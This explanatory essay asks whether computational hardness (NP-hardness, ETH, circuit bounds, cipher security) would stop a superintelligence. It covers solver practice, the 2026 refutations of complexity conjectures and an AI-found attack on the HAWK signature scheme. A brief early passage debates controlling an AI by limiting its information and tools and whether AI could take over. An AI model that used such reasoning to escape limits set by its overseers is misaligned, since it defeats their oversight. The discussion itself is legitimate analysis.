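Ciphers come closest to meeting these conditions, because the defender chooses the problem and an almost correct key is worthless. But the weak point is usually somewhere other than the cipher. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the mail to install bugs and tapped the private cables between data centers. Gwern concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security. Many of these attacks, however, required physical access, legal powers or help from companies.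 Two people who guard their devices, and use them only to write and encrypt messages, can block most of them. An eavesdropper then has to break the cipher or get to a device.

Complexity theorists also disagree about people's chances against AI. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, are more optimistic than Gwern, but they say their claims are not mathematically proven. Their Swedish data showed lower cognitive scores among chief executives than among doctors, but AI Impacts suggests that intelligence may trade off against other skills executives need, such as charisma. In that case, the data wouldn't show that greater intelligence would add little to running a company.

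People might still beat a superintelligence if they have more resources. In the pinball discussion, one participant argues that even an infinitely intelligent Go player would lose to an average human given enough extra stones, so people could control an AI by limiting its information and tools. Another replies that people who aren't worried about AI are already trying to give it as many resources as they can.

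## Hard in the worst case, often easy in practice

NP-hardness describes the hardest inputs of each size, so it would hold back a superintelligence only if the problems it had to solve were among them. The travelling salesman problem is a good case for judging how often engineers meet such inputs, because people have spent decades trying to solve large examples exactly.

### Shortest tours and their proofs

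A laptop can find the shortest route through 22 cities in a few seconds, although newspapers regularly report that computers can't solve even small cases of this problem. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a Washington Post claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years for 22 cities. That is about right for a program that tries every tour, since there are 21!/2 of them, or 2.6 × 10¹⁹, and checking a billion a second would take about 800 years. But a method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 builds up the shortest paths through ever larger subsets of the cities. It needs only about n²2ⁿ steps for n cities, which is two billion steps for 22 cities.

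Newer methods can solve much larger problems. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes how the program Concorde found the shortest tour through 85,900 points in a chip-design problem from Bell Laboratories in 2005 and 2006. The computation took more than 136 years of processor time. The South Korean bar tour followed in 2025. The number of possible routes between the bars is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros, yet the team proved that no other order would save even one second of the estimated 178 days of walking.

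Keld Helsgaun's program LKH, which searches for short tours, found the shortest one the day after he received the data. Proving that no shorter tour exists took about two more months. For the proof, Concorde gives each link between two stops a number from 0 to 1 and requires the numbers on the links at each stop to add up to 2. Any real tour satisfies this rule, with 1 for each link it uses and 0 for the rest. The shortest solution that allows fractions therefore can't be longer than the shortest tour, so its length is a lower bound.

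Concorde then raises the bound by adding more rules that every tour obeys. One is that the links leading out of any group of stops must add up to at least 2, which rules out separate loops. When new rules stop helping, the program picks a link and splits the problem into two subproblems, one where the tour uses the link and one where it doesn't. The tour is proven optimal once the bound in every subproblem reaches the tour's length. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, the search needed 2,121 subproblems, while an earlier tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments needed 386,025. The team had changed its strategy in between, but doesn't know how much of the improvement was luck.

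Nobody has proved that any tour of the 1,904,711 cities in the world tour problem is the shortest, but the best known tour is close. Yuichi Nagata set the current record on October 17, 2025. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* gives its length as about 7.516 million kilometers, and a lower bound from 2007 shows that every tour is at least 7.512 million. The record is therefore at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible tour, and even a superintelligence with unlimited time could save no more than 3,538 kilometers. For a larger problem with 265,637,087 stars, a team from Google, Roskilde University and the University of Waterloo found a tour at most 0.023% longer than the shortest possible.

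These instances are manageable because distances on a map or in space aren't arbitrary. Two neighboring cities are about equally far from any third one, so a good tour rarely needs a long link, and a solver can ignore nearly all pairs of cities. If the distances could be any numbers, even finding a tour within a fixed multiple of the shortest length would be NP-hard. Sanjeev Arora showed in 1996 that, for points on a plane, a polynomial-time algorithm can get within any fixed percentage of the shortest length.

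### Formulas with millions of variables

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes a formula true. The formula is usually a list of clauses, such as "x is true or y is false", that must all be true. Chip designers use SAT to check whether two versions of a circuit could give different outputs. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every problem in NP reduces to SAT.

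Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and continues until it finds a solution or a contradiction. If it finds a contradiction, it identifies the guesses that caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination. These solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables.

Nobody has fully explained this. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) reviews the candidate explanations. One is low treewidth, which would guarantee a fast solution, but industrial formulas often have high treewidth and are still easy. Another is a small "backdoor", a set of variables that makes the rest of the formula easy once the solver fixes their values. But many industrial formulas have large backdoors, and backdoor size is a poor predictor of running time.

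Community structure looked more promising. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) found that the variables in industrial formulas fall into clear clusters with few connections between them, while random formulas have almost no clusters. But *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proved that SAT remains NP-hard even when the clusters are clear.

Singh and colleagues suggest that solvers work through a formula in chunks, carrying forward only a short summary of what they have learned. They call a suitable division into chunks and summaries a proofdoor. They proved that a formula with a small proofdoor has a short proof, and that formulas for checking floating-point addition have small proofdoors. These results cover only some kinds of circuit, and the solver must still make the right choices to find the proof. But engineers build circuits from parts they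 can understand separately, and a solver may benefit from the same divisions.

### Proteins that evolved to fold

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a passage in which Ramez Naam gives some cases of protein folding as examples of exponential difficulty. Theorems support this in the hydrophobic-polar model, which treats a protein as a chain of two kinds of bead on a grid. The task is to find the fold that brings the most water-avoiding beads together. In 1998 two groups of researchers proved this task NP-hard, one for flat grids and the other for cubic ones.

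In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 nevertheless predicted protein structures in a blind test with a median score of 92.4 out of 100. Predictions that score about 90 are comparable to laboratory measurements.

One reason is that natural proteins are unusually easy cases. If each of 100 amino acids could take three shapes, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ arrangements, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Many small proteins fold in a fraction of a second, which is too fast to go through them all. A chain that tangled or settled into a different shape each time would usually be useless to the cell, and evolution would tend to remove it. So most proteins in living things are ones that a simple physical process can fold.

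AlphaFold also avoids the task in the theorems, which is to find the arrangement with the lowest energy. It learned from structures that biologists had already measured, and it compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often comes with a matching mutation in the other, so the comparison shows which parts of the chain are close together. The method is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives. It would have little evidence to use for the artificial chains that make the grid model NP-hard, but biologists rarely need to fold those. Someone designing a new protein can also discard any candidate whose shape is hard to predict.

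### Adding noise to the worst case

Mathematicians do have a good explanation for one practical success. Concorde spends much of its time on linear programming, which means finding the best values for a set of quantities under linear constraints. The allowed values form a many-sided solid, and the simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, moves from corner to corner, improving the result at each step. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems with n variables where the standard version of the method visits all 2ⁿ corners. With 50 variables, at a million corners a second, that would take 36 years, but the method usually finishes quickly on real problems.

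Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the difference in 2001 with a technique they called smoothed analysis. An adversary chooses the worst input x, and then random noise changes every number in it slightly. The smoothed running time is

max over x of E[T(x + σg)],

where T is the running time, g is random noise from a bell curve, σ is the size of the noise relative to the input, and E is the average over the noise. With σ = 0 this is the ordinary worst case. When σ is very large the noise swamps the input, so the result is an average case. Spielman and Teng proved that for one version of the simplex method, the smoothed time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/σ.

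So small errors in prices or measurements are enough to eliminate the slow cases. This is less reassuring if an opponent can set every digit exactly. The result also doesn't carry over easily to logical formulas, where changing a few symbols changes the question. Klee and Minty's examples limit only the simplex method. Other algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time even in the worst case, as Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979.

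### Twenty pigeonholes

SAT solvers have a similar weakness, which shows up on a very simple problem called the pigeonhole problem. The problem is whether n + 1 pigeons can fit into n holes with no two sharing. *Notes on "Bounds on BDD-Based Bucket Elimination"* (2023) writes it as a formula with two kinds of clauses. One clause per pigeon requires it to be in some hole, and one clause for each pair of pigeons and each hole forbids the pair to share that hole. Three pigeons and two holes give six variables and nine clauses.

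Conflict-driven solvers reason by resolution, which combines two clauses that disagree about one variable. From "C or x" and "D or not x", it derives "C or D". If this eventually produces an empty clause, the formula can't be satisfied. For example, take three pigeons and two holes, A and B, and suppose pigeon 2 is in A. Then pigeon 1 must be in B, which leaves pigeon 3 only A, where pigeon 2 already is. So pigeon 2 can't be in A. By the same reasoning it can't be in B, so it has nowhere to go. Written out as resolution, this argument takes only ten steps.

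In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with the number of holes. His theorem doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture. *Lower bounds for set-blocked clauses proofs* (2024) explains that a conflict-driven solver is essentially searching for a resolution proof, so it can't finish faster than the shortest one allows. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) found that the work done by Kissat, a leading solver, grew exponentially on this problem. Standard solvers tend to stall between ten and twenty holes, though twenty holes need only 420 variables and 4,221 clauses, which is tiny by industrial standards.

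The problem is easy to solve by counting. Giving every pigeon a hole takes at least n + 1 placements, but there can be at most n if no hole has more than one pigeon. Resolution can't express this argument efficiently because it has no way to write a sum. *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability II* (2011) shows that translating "at least k of these m variables are true" takes as many clauses as there are ways to choose k − 1 items from m. For "at least 10 of 20", that is 167,960 clauses. With sums available, the pigeonhole problem takes only polynomial time. Stephen Cook also found a proof of about n⁴ steps using extended resolution, which can define new variables.

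These stronger methods are hard to build into every solver because, as *Lower bounds for set-blocked clauses proofs* notes, nobody has a widely useful rule for deciding which new variables to introduce. Solvers that use some of the stronger methods can find short pigeonhole proofs automatically, but they perform worse than ordinary solvers on other formulas.

A specialized program avoids this tradeoff. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had AI coding agents write a separate solver for each of 189 families of formulas. On 31 pigeonhole formulas that the agents had not seen, the specialized solver settled 30, compared with 23 for the best of four competition-winning solvers. Haken's theorem still holds, but it limits only solvers that rely on resolution, just as the lower bound on comparison sorting limits only algorithms that sort by comparing.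 With enough holes, an AI that could only use resolution would get stuck however intelligent it was, while one that could count would finish quickly.

### Formulas that nobody designed

Random formulas are more troublesome because there may be no hidden argument to find. Suppose a program generates m clauses on n variables, choosing three variables for each clause at random and deciding by coin flip whether each one should be true or false. Any given assignment satisfies a clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is

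2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ.

This is less than 1 when there are more than 5.19 clauses per variable, so nearly all large formulas above that ratio cannot be satisfied. The switch from satisfiable to unsatisfiable actually comes at a lower ratio, about 4.27 according to calculations from statistical physics. Mathematicians had long conjectured that each clause length has a single ratio where the switch happens, but had proved this only for clauses of two variables and for very long clauses. OpenAI proved it for every fixed length in 2026, and *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (2026) explains the proof.

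Solvers take longest on random formulas near the ratio of clauses to variables where the formulas switch from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable. Well below that ratio, there are many solutions, and well above it, solvers reach contradictions sooner. Near it, a random formula with several hundred variables can be harder than an industrial one with a million. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random formulas with too many clauses to satisfy almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs.

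Counting makes the pigeonhole problem easy, but nobody has found a similar trick here or proved that none exists. *Contested Cluster Selectors* (2026) describes Bresler and Huang's proof that a broad class of algorithms, the low-degree polynomial ones, fails on formulas that have solutions once there are too many clauses per variable. This happens close to the point where the best known algorithms fail. The class includes local algorithms, which set each variable using only the clauses near it, and some message-passing methods. It doesn't include Gaussian elimination, the standard polynomial-time method for solving systems of linear equations. So a superintelligence might still find an efficient method outside this class. People who want hard instances, such as cipher designers, also lack a proof that no efficient method exists.

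### When an approximation is just as hard

Approximation works well for tours on a map but much less well for MAX-3SAT, where the goal is to satisfy as many three-variable clauses as possible. Each clause fails under only one of the eight settings of its variables, so setting the variables by coin flip satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm, however intelligent its designer, can guarantee any fixed fraction above 7/8, even for formulas where some assignment satisfies every clause.

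His proof builds on the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem of 1992. The theorem shows how to write a proof that an NP problem has a solution in a format where a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a correct proof and rejects any attempted proof of a false claim at least half the time.

Håstad reduced the number of bits to three. His checker tests whether their sum is odd or even, as required. If the claim is true, some proof passes almost every test. If it's false, no proof passes much more than half of them. Each test translates into four clauses, and three bits that fail the test break exactly one of the four. A false claim therefore produces a formula where every assignment breaks close to

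1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8

of the clauses. For a true claim, some assignment satisfies nearly all of them. An algorithm that could always satisfy 90% of the clauses in the second kind of formula would tell the two apart, and so would solve every problem in NP. (Håstad used a more elaborate checker for formulas where every clause can hold at once.)

This is still a worst-case result, and a solver may well satisfy every clause of a formula from a chip factory.

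### Can a machine learn to behave like a person?

Van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) apply worst-case hardness to AI itself. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, they say they have proved that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that any AI built in the short run is at best a decoy.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can sample examples of situations paired with human behavior. She needs to find a program A, of limited length, that does slightly better than chance in a new situation s:

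Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of possible behaviors, and Bₛ is the set of those that suit the situation. The margin ε(n) can be small, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, where n is the size of the situation's description. She also doesn't have to succeed every time.

The proof uses a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be hard. A solver receives examples with yes-or-no labels and has to decide whether some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does meaningfully better than a coin flip. Anyone with a fast method for Dr. Ingenia's task could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If that program beat chance, the short, fast program must exist. So a fast method for her task would also solve Hirahara's problem.

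Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the examples in Hirahara's problem need not resemble human behavior, so a method could work perfectly on human data and fail on those examples. The reduction needs a learner that succeeds on every source of data that a fast program can sample from, which is a much harder task than Dr. Ingenia's. Guerzhoy then replaces human behavior with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof still holds without changes, yet neural networks learned to classify ImageNet years ago. The same proof would imply that learning to tell dark images from bright ones is intractable.

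Van Rooij and colleagues say their result is a reliable lower bound because they gave Dr. Ingenia idealized conditions. But they also required her method to work on every source of data, which makes the job harder, and they didn't show that the idealizations make up for this.

The proof might be repaired by using the fact that people can carry out algorithms. Some algorithms, such as cryptographic hash functions, have outputs that nobody knows how to predict from examples, so human data could contain parts that no machine can learn. Guerzhoy doubts that this would rescue the proof. People usually need pen and paper for such calculations, and seeing the intermediate steps may make the calculations easier to learn. The training data may even include code for the same algorithm. If the data leaves out something essential, such as a secret key, prediction fails, but this isn't an interesting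 limit on human-like AI.

Guerzhoy is right about the proof. It shows that no fast learner can succeed on every source of data, so a successful one has to make assumptions that suit its data. It doesn't show that suitable assumptions for human behavior don't exist or can't be found. Language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, which is some evidence that such assumptions exist. But writing is only part of what people do, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is feasible.

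### Judging a new design problem

There is no complete test for whether a problem will be hard in practice. Singh and colleagues proved that even deciding whether a general family of formulas has short proofs is undecidable. But an engineer can make a good guess by asking:

1. Where do the instances come from? Circuits, road maps and proteins have useful structure. Random generators produce little of it, and an opponent may remove it deliberately.
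2. How good does the answer have to be? If a lower bound shows that the current design is within 0.05% of the best, it hardly matters that the last step is hard.
3. How quickly does the running time grow on small versions, using several different methods?
4. Can the designer avoid the awkward cases, like someone who discards proteins with unpredictable shapes?

The third question needs several methods because relying on one can be misleading. *Hardness of Random Reordered Encodings of Parity for Resolution and CDCL* (2024) studied formulas that combine only two constraints, each on whether the number of true variables is odd or even. For almost all orderings of the variables, resolution needs exponentially long proofs, and in experiments the solving time rose with treewidth. Gaussian elimination, however, solves the same constraints in polynomial time.

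Recent work with AI systems shows that a change of method can improve results. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had AI agents repeatedly improve existing general-purpose SAT solvers. After 70 rounds, the best version solved 347 formulas from the 2025 SAT Competition, about 4% more than the 334 solved by that year's winner.

Green and colleagues got larger gains by giving up generality. Their specialists cost $37 each on average and beat the best general solver on 121 of the 189 families. The average speedup was fivefold, including the time to check the answers. A solver made from over a hundred prototype specialists won the SAT track of the 2026 competition. The agents didn't invent new algorithms. They recognized what kind of problem a formula had started as, and picked a known method that suited it. The results varied a lot between families,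 as these counts of unseen formulas solved within ten minutes show:

| Type of formula | Best general solver | Best AI-written specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Matching n + 1 items to n partners | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Covering a chessboard that lacks two corners with dominoes | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Multiplying polynomials with few products | 5 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Comparing two circuits | 74 of 105 | 46 of 105 |
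| Planning | 81 of 134 | 62 of 134 |
| Comparing two multiplier circuits | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The matching and chessboard formulas are closely related to the pigeonhole problem, and a counting argument settles them. For planning and general circuit comparison, an agent working for two hours couldn't match general solvers that people have spent decades developing.

A long-standing record isn't good evidence of a limit either. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes its own algorithms, improved the best known solutions to 13 open mathematical problems. MODAL's *Team Sets New Records in Mathematical Optimization with FICO Xpress* reports that within weeks, researchers using a conventional solver beat several of its results, including some on packing circles. On those problems, both the earlier human records and AlphaEvolve's had left room for easy improvement.

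The multiplier formulas look like the best candidates for real hardness, since every method in the comparison failed on them. But Singh and colleagues point out that formulas for checking whether a multiplier gives the same result for x × y and y × x have short resolution proofs, although researchers had conjectured otherwise. Years of failure don't prove an instance hard in the way that a fast solution proves it easy, because there may be a better method that nobody has found yet.

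## Which limits are proved and which are only assumed

Few of the hardness limits in arguments about superintelligence have been proved, and most depend on conjectures. In the last months of 2026, AI systems disproved several of these conjectures and proved others.

### Limits that need no conjecture

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that a computer with enough extra time can solve problems it couldn't solve before. Take two time limits, f(n) and g(n), for inputs of size n. If g(n) log g(n) grows more slowly than f(n), then some yes-or-no problem has a program that always finishes within f(n) steps but none that always finishes within g(n). (The limit f must be one that a program can keep track of as it runs, which is true of ordinary formulas such as n² or 2ⁿ.)

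The proof constructs the hard problem from a program D. D takes the text of another program as input, runs that program on its own text for up to f(n) steps, and gives the opposite answer. Suppose some faster program P always agreed with D. Given the text of P, D would have time to finish the run and give the opposite of P's answer, so P can't always agree with D. The extra factor of log g(n) covers the added time needed to run one program inside another.

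Some problems take exponential time whether or not P equals NP. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981 that chess on an n × n board is one of them, so no polynomial-time program can always tell who wins. The theorem does not apply to the ordinary 8 × 8 board.

Cryptography has an even stronger guarantee, which holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The one-time pad combines each bit of a message with one bit of a random key, flipping the message bit if the key bit is 1. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that this gives perfect secrecy, meaning

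Pr[message = m | ciphertext = c] = Pr[message = m].

Seeing the ciphertext doesn't change the eavesdropper's estimate of how likely each message is. For example, a six-letter ciphertext decrypts to ATTACK under one key and to DEFEND under another, equally likely key. A superintelligence that tried every key would end up with a list of every six-letter string.

Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. A one-terabyte drive holds enough key for a billion thousand-character messages, but someone has to deliver it, and both sides have to guard their copies. They must also never reuse any of the key, because combining two ciphertexts made with the same key cancels it out. Soviet manufacturers duplicated some pad pages in the 1940s, and American codebreakers read at least parts of about 3,000 messages.

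Proofs like these are rare for the problems people most want to solve. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes the natural route to one. A program that runs for T steps can be turned into a circuit with about T log T gates, so proving that an NP problem needs very large circuits would prove that P ≠ NP. For decades, the best lower bounds for general circuits were little more than three gates per input, according to Maier's *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (2026). In late November 2026, Huanyi Zhou's *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* extended a new bound by Weis to certain ways of writing SAT as a string of bits. The extended bound shows that the number of gates must grow faster than the number of inputs, which is still far from showing that it grows faster than every polynomial.

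### The fall of the exponential time hypothesis

Researchers had no proof of a limit, so they assumed one and worked out what followed from it. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which is that there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in O(2^(εn)) steps. 3-SAT is the version of SAT where each clause has at most three variables.

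The known algorithms fitted this pattern. Trying every assignment of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (John Cook, 2026) gives the example of a 1985 method that takes about 1.618ⁿ. For 100 variables, that cuts the number of steps from about 10³⁰ to less than 10²¹. Later algorithms reduced the base further, but under ETH it can't get arbitrarily close to 1.

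It can. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm on October 16, with no human input. OpenAI announced its own on October 26. Both companies checked their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)),

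for formulas with any fixed clause length. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a network of K tables in which every pair shares some bits. The answer is a sum over all settings of those bits. The algorithm rewrites this sum as a combination of positive and negative terms that each take less computation, merges groups of tables, and repeats. Each level of merging handles a network with the square of the previous number of tables, so log K doubles. Each shared bit's contribution to the exponent of the running time falls by a factor of about √2. After many levels, that contribution is proportional to 1/√(log K), which produces the square root in the running time.

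This improvement grows extremely slowly. For a million variables, log log n / √(log n) is about 0.97 with logarithms to base 2, so even if the hidden constant were 1, the exponent would shrink by only 3%. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only above 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculates a similar threshold of 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses, or about 10¹⁰¹⁹², for formulas with as many clauses as variables. Tightening the construction lowers this to 2⁴²⁰, or about 10¹²⁶. For 3-SAT formulas in general, the threshold still has more than two billion digits.

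OpenAI's algorithm is no more usable than Anthropic's. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every assignment on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Majdoddin showed, using a simplified formula for the running time, that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid as Anthropic's can speed up general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so a useful algorithm would need a different design, not just better engineering.

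### What happened to the limits built on it

The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is the conjecture that for every ε > 0 there is some clause length k for which k-SAT can't be solved in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. SETH implies ETH, so disproving ETH disproved SETH too. One of the best-known limits that relied on SETH concerns edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. The textbook method takes about n² steps for strings of length n. For two strings of three billion letters each, roughly the length of the human genome, that is about 9 × 10¹⁸ steps.

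In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed that a substantially faster method would refute SETH. Guangyan Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, explains the main steps:

1. Split a formula's N variables into two halves, and list all 2^(N/2) settings of each half.
2. For each setting, write a row of bits with one bit per clause. The bit is 0 if the setting already satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't.
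3. Look for a row from each list such that the two rows never have a 1 in the same place. Such a pair exists exactly when the formula has a solution.
4. Turn the two lists into two strings, each only slightly longer than 2^(N/2), whose edit distance reveals whether there is such a pair.

An algorithm that found edit distances in n^1.9 steps would solve SAT in about 2^(0.95N) steps. SETH ruled this out, but it would no longer be surprising, because faster algorithms now exist for every fixed clause length. The n² limit on edit distance has lost this support, though nobody has published an algorithm that beats it.

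Zhou restores the limit with a different assumption, about formulas whose clauses get longer as the number of variables grows. The new algorithms' guarantee doesn't cover these formulas. But the assumption dates only from 2026, so researchers have had much less time to try to disprove it than SETH. For many uses, the exact answer has also become less important. *Edit Distance Approximation* (2026) notes that on October 6 OpenAI announced a randomized algorithm that comes within any chosen percentage of the true distance in almost linear time.

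Most limits based on ETH itself need only small changes. Brunner and colleagues replace ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. This hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any ε > 0. For a million variables and ε = 0.01, that is still about 2^871,000 steps, so the weaker limit barely helps a solver. ETH also implied that the time to find the shortest tour through n points on a plane has an exponent that grows at least as fast as √n. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out an exponent that grows as n^0.49, or as any other power of n below one half.

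The new algorithms don't speed up every related problem either. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that they help with finding a large set of unlinked points in a network, but don't obviously help when the solution has to be connected. Describing a connected solution as a formula takes about n log n variables, and with that many variables the new running time is worse than 2ⁿ.

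Two other standard assumptions were disproved in the same month. One was that checking whether any three of n numbers add up to zero takes about n² steps. The other was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n³ steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, gave faster algorithms for both problems. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, credit those algorithms to Anthropic. Chan and colleagues then disproved the corresponding assumption for every odd count of numbers from five up. Many lower bounds in geometry depended on the three-number version. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) bases many of them on another conjecture instead.

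Under all of these failed conjectures, the best known running time was essentially the best possible. P ≠ NP is a much weaker claim. It rules out only polynomial-time algorithms for the NP-hard problems, so it is compatible with many unexpected results that would refute a more precise claim. Still, expert confidence turned out to be a poor guide. "Nobody I know expected it," the algorithms researcher Fedor Fomin said of the ETH result, as quoted in Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%.

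### New limits that AI proved

AI systems also turned some open questions into proved limits. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method takes about n³ arithmetic operations. The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, is the smallest power of n that algorithms can approach. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that ω is at most 2.81, and by 2026 researchers had lowered this bound to 2.371177. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) describes how OpenAI then lowered it to 9/4.

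Many computer scientists expected ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, to be 2. But Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI released a proof on November 24 that ω can't be less than 9/4. The exponent is therefore exactly 2.25, and this doesn't depend on any conjecture. For matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the school method takes 10¹² operations, Strassen's takes 1.7 × 10¹¹, and n^2.25 is 10⁹.

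That doesn't mean a thousandfold speedup is available. OpenAI's first proof of the upper bound didn't construct an algorithm, and according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026) it gives no matrix size at which one would be competitive. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* constructs one, but the exponent alone doesn't show how large the matrices must be for it to be worthwhile. The lower bound means a superintelligence can't find a general method whose number of arithmetic operations grows like n^2.2, but it leaves open faster methods for special matrices, such as those that are mostly zeros.

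Another major conjecture, still unproved, is that two classes called VP and VNP, algebraic versions of P and NP, are different. The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, the permanent replaces every minus sign in the determinant's formula with a plus. Circuits of polynomial size that use only addition, multiplication and constants can compute the determinant. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no such circuits can compute the permanent.

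Anthropic published a proof on November 23, and OpenAI published another later the same day. Aaronson gives Anthropic's lower bound on the circuit size as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) and OpenAI's as exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)), where Ω hides a constant factor. Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial, but only slightly. If the constant in Anthropic's bound is 1, a matrix with 1,000 rows needs at least 510,000 gates, which is fewer than its million entries. The proofs rule out polynomial-size circuits, but their bounds are far below the roughly 2ⁿ gates in the best known circuits.

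### P versus NP in December 2026

P versus NP is still open. The separation of VP and VNP doesn't settle it, because algebraic circuits can only add and multiply, while computer programs can also examine individual bits and use them to choose the next step. Aaronson nevertheless raised his confidence in P ≠ NP to 96% after those proofs, and wrote the next day that he felt a proof was "not far".

Mathematicians know why some approaches to P versus NP fail. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem relies on running programs without examining how they work. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that arguments of this kind can't settle P versus NP. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found an obstacle to many circuit arguments, which rely on an easily tested property that separates hard functions from easy ones. Strong ciphers produce functions that are easy to compute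 but look random, so such a test would help break the ciphers. If the ciphers are as strong as people hope, these arguments can't work. A third obstacle, from 2008, blocks an algebraic extension of the arguments that Baker, Gill and Solovay ruled out.

People are now using AI agents to look for a way past these obstacles. Maier describes a public project whose 117 agents had produced 457 computer-checked intermediate results within about a day, though none was a major step. The agents pursue both possible answers. For security reasons, the project would withhold any fast algorithm it found for an NP-hard problem.

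### What AI has done to cryptography

Cryptographers can't prove that their ciphers are hard to break, except for the one-time pad and a few similar methods. The main evidence for other ciphers is that experts have tried to break them and failed. AI weakens this evidence because it may break designs that have withstood years of human effort.

The signature scheme HAWK relies on the assumption that comparing lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, is difficult. Its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. Earlier researchers had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would help an attacker, and Mythos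 found such a symmetry.

For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack still takes exponential time, so doubling the key size would restore the original security. But larger keys would remove much of the efficiency that made HAWK appealing.

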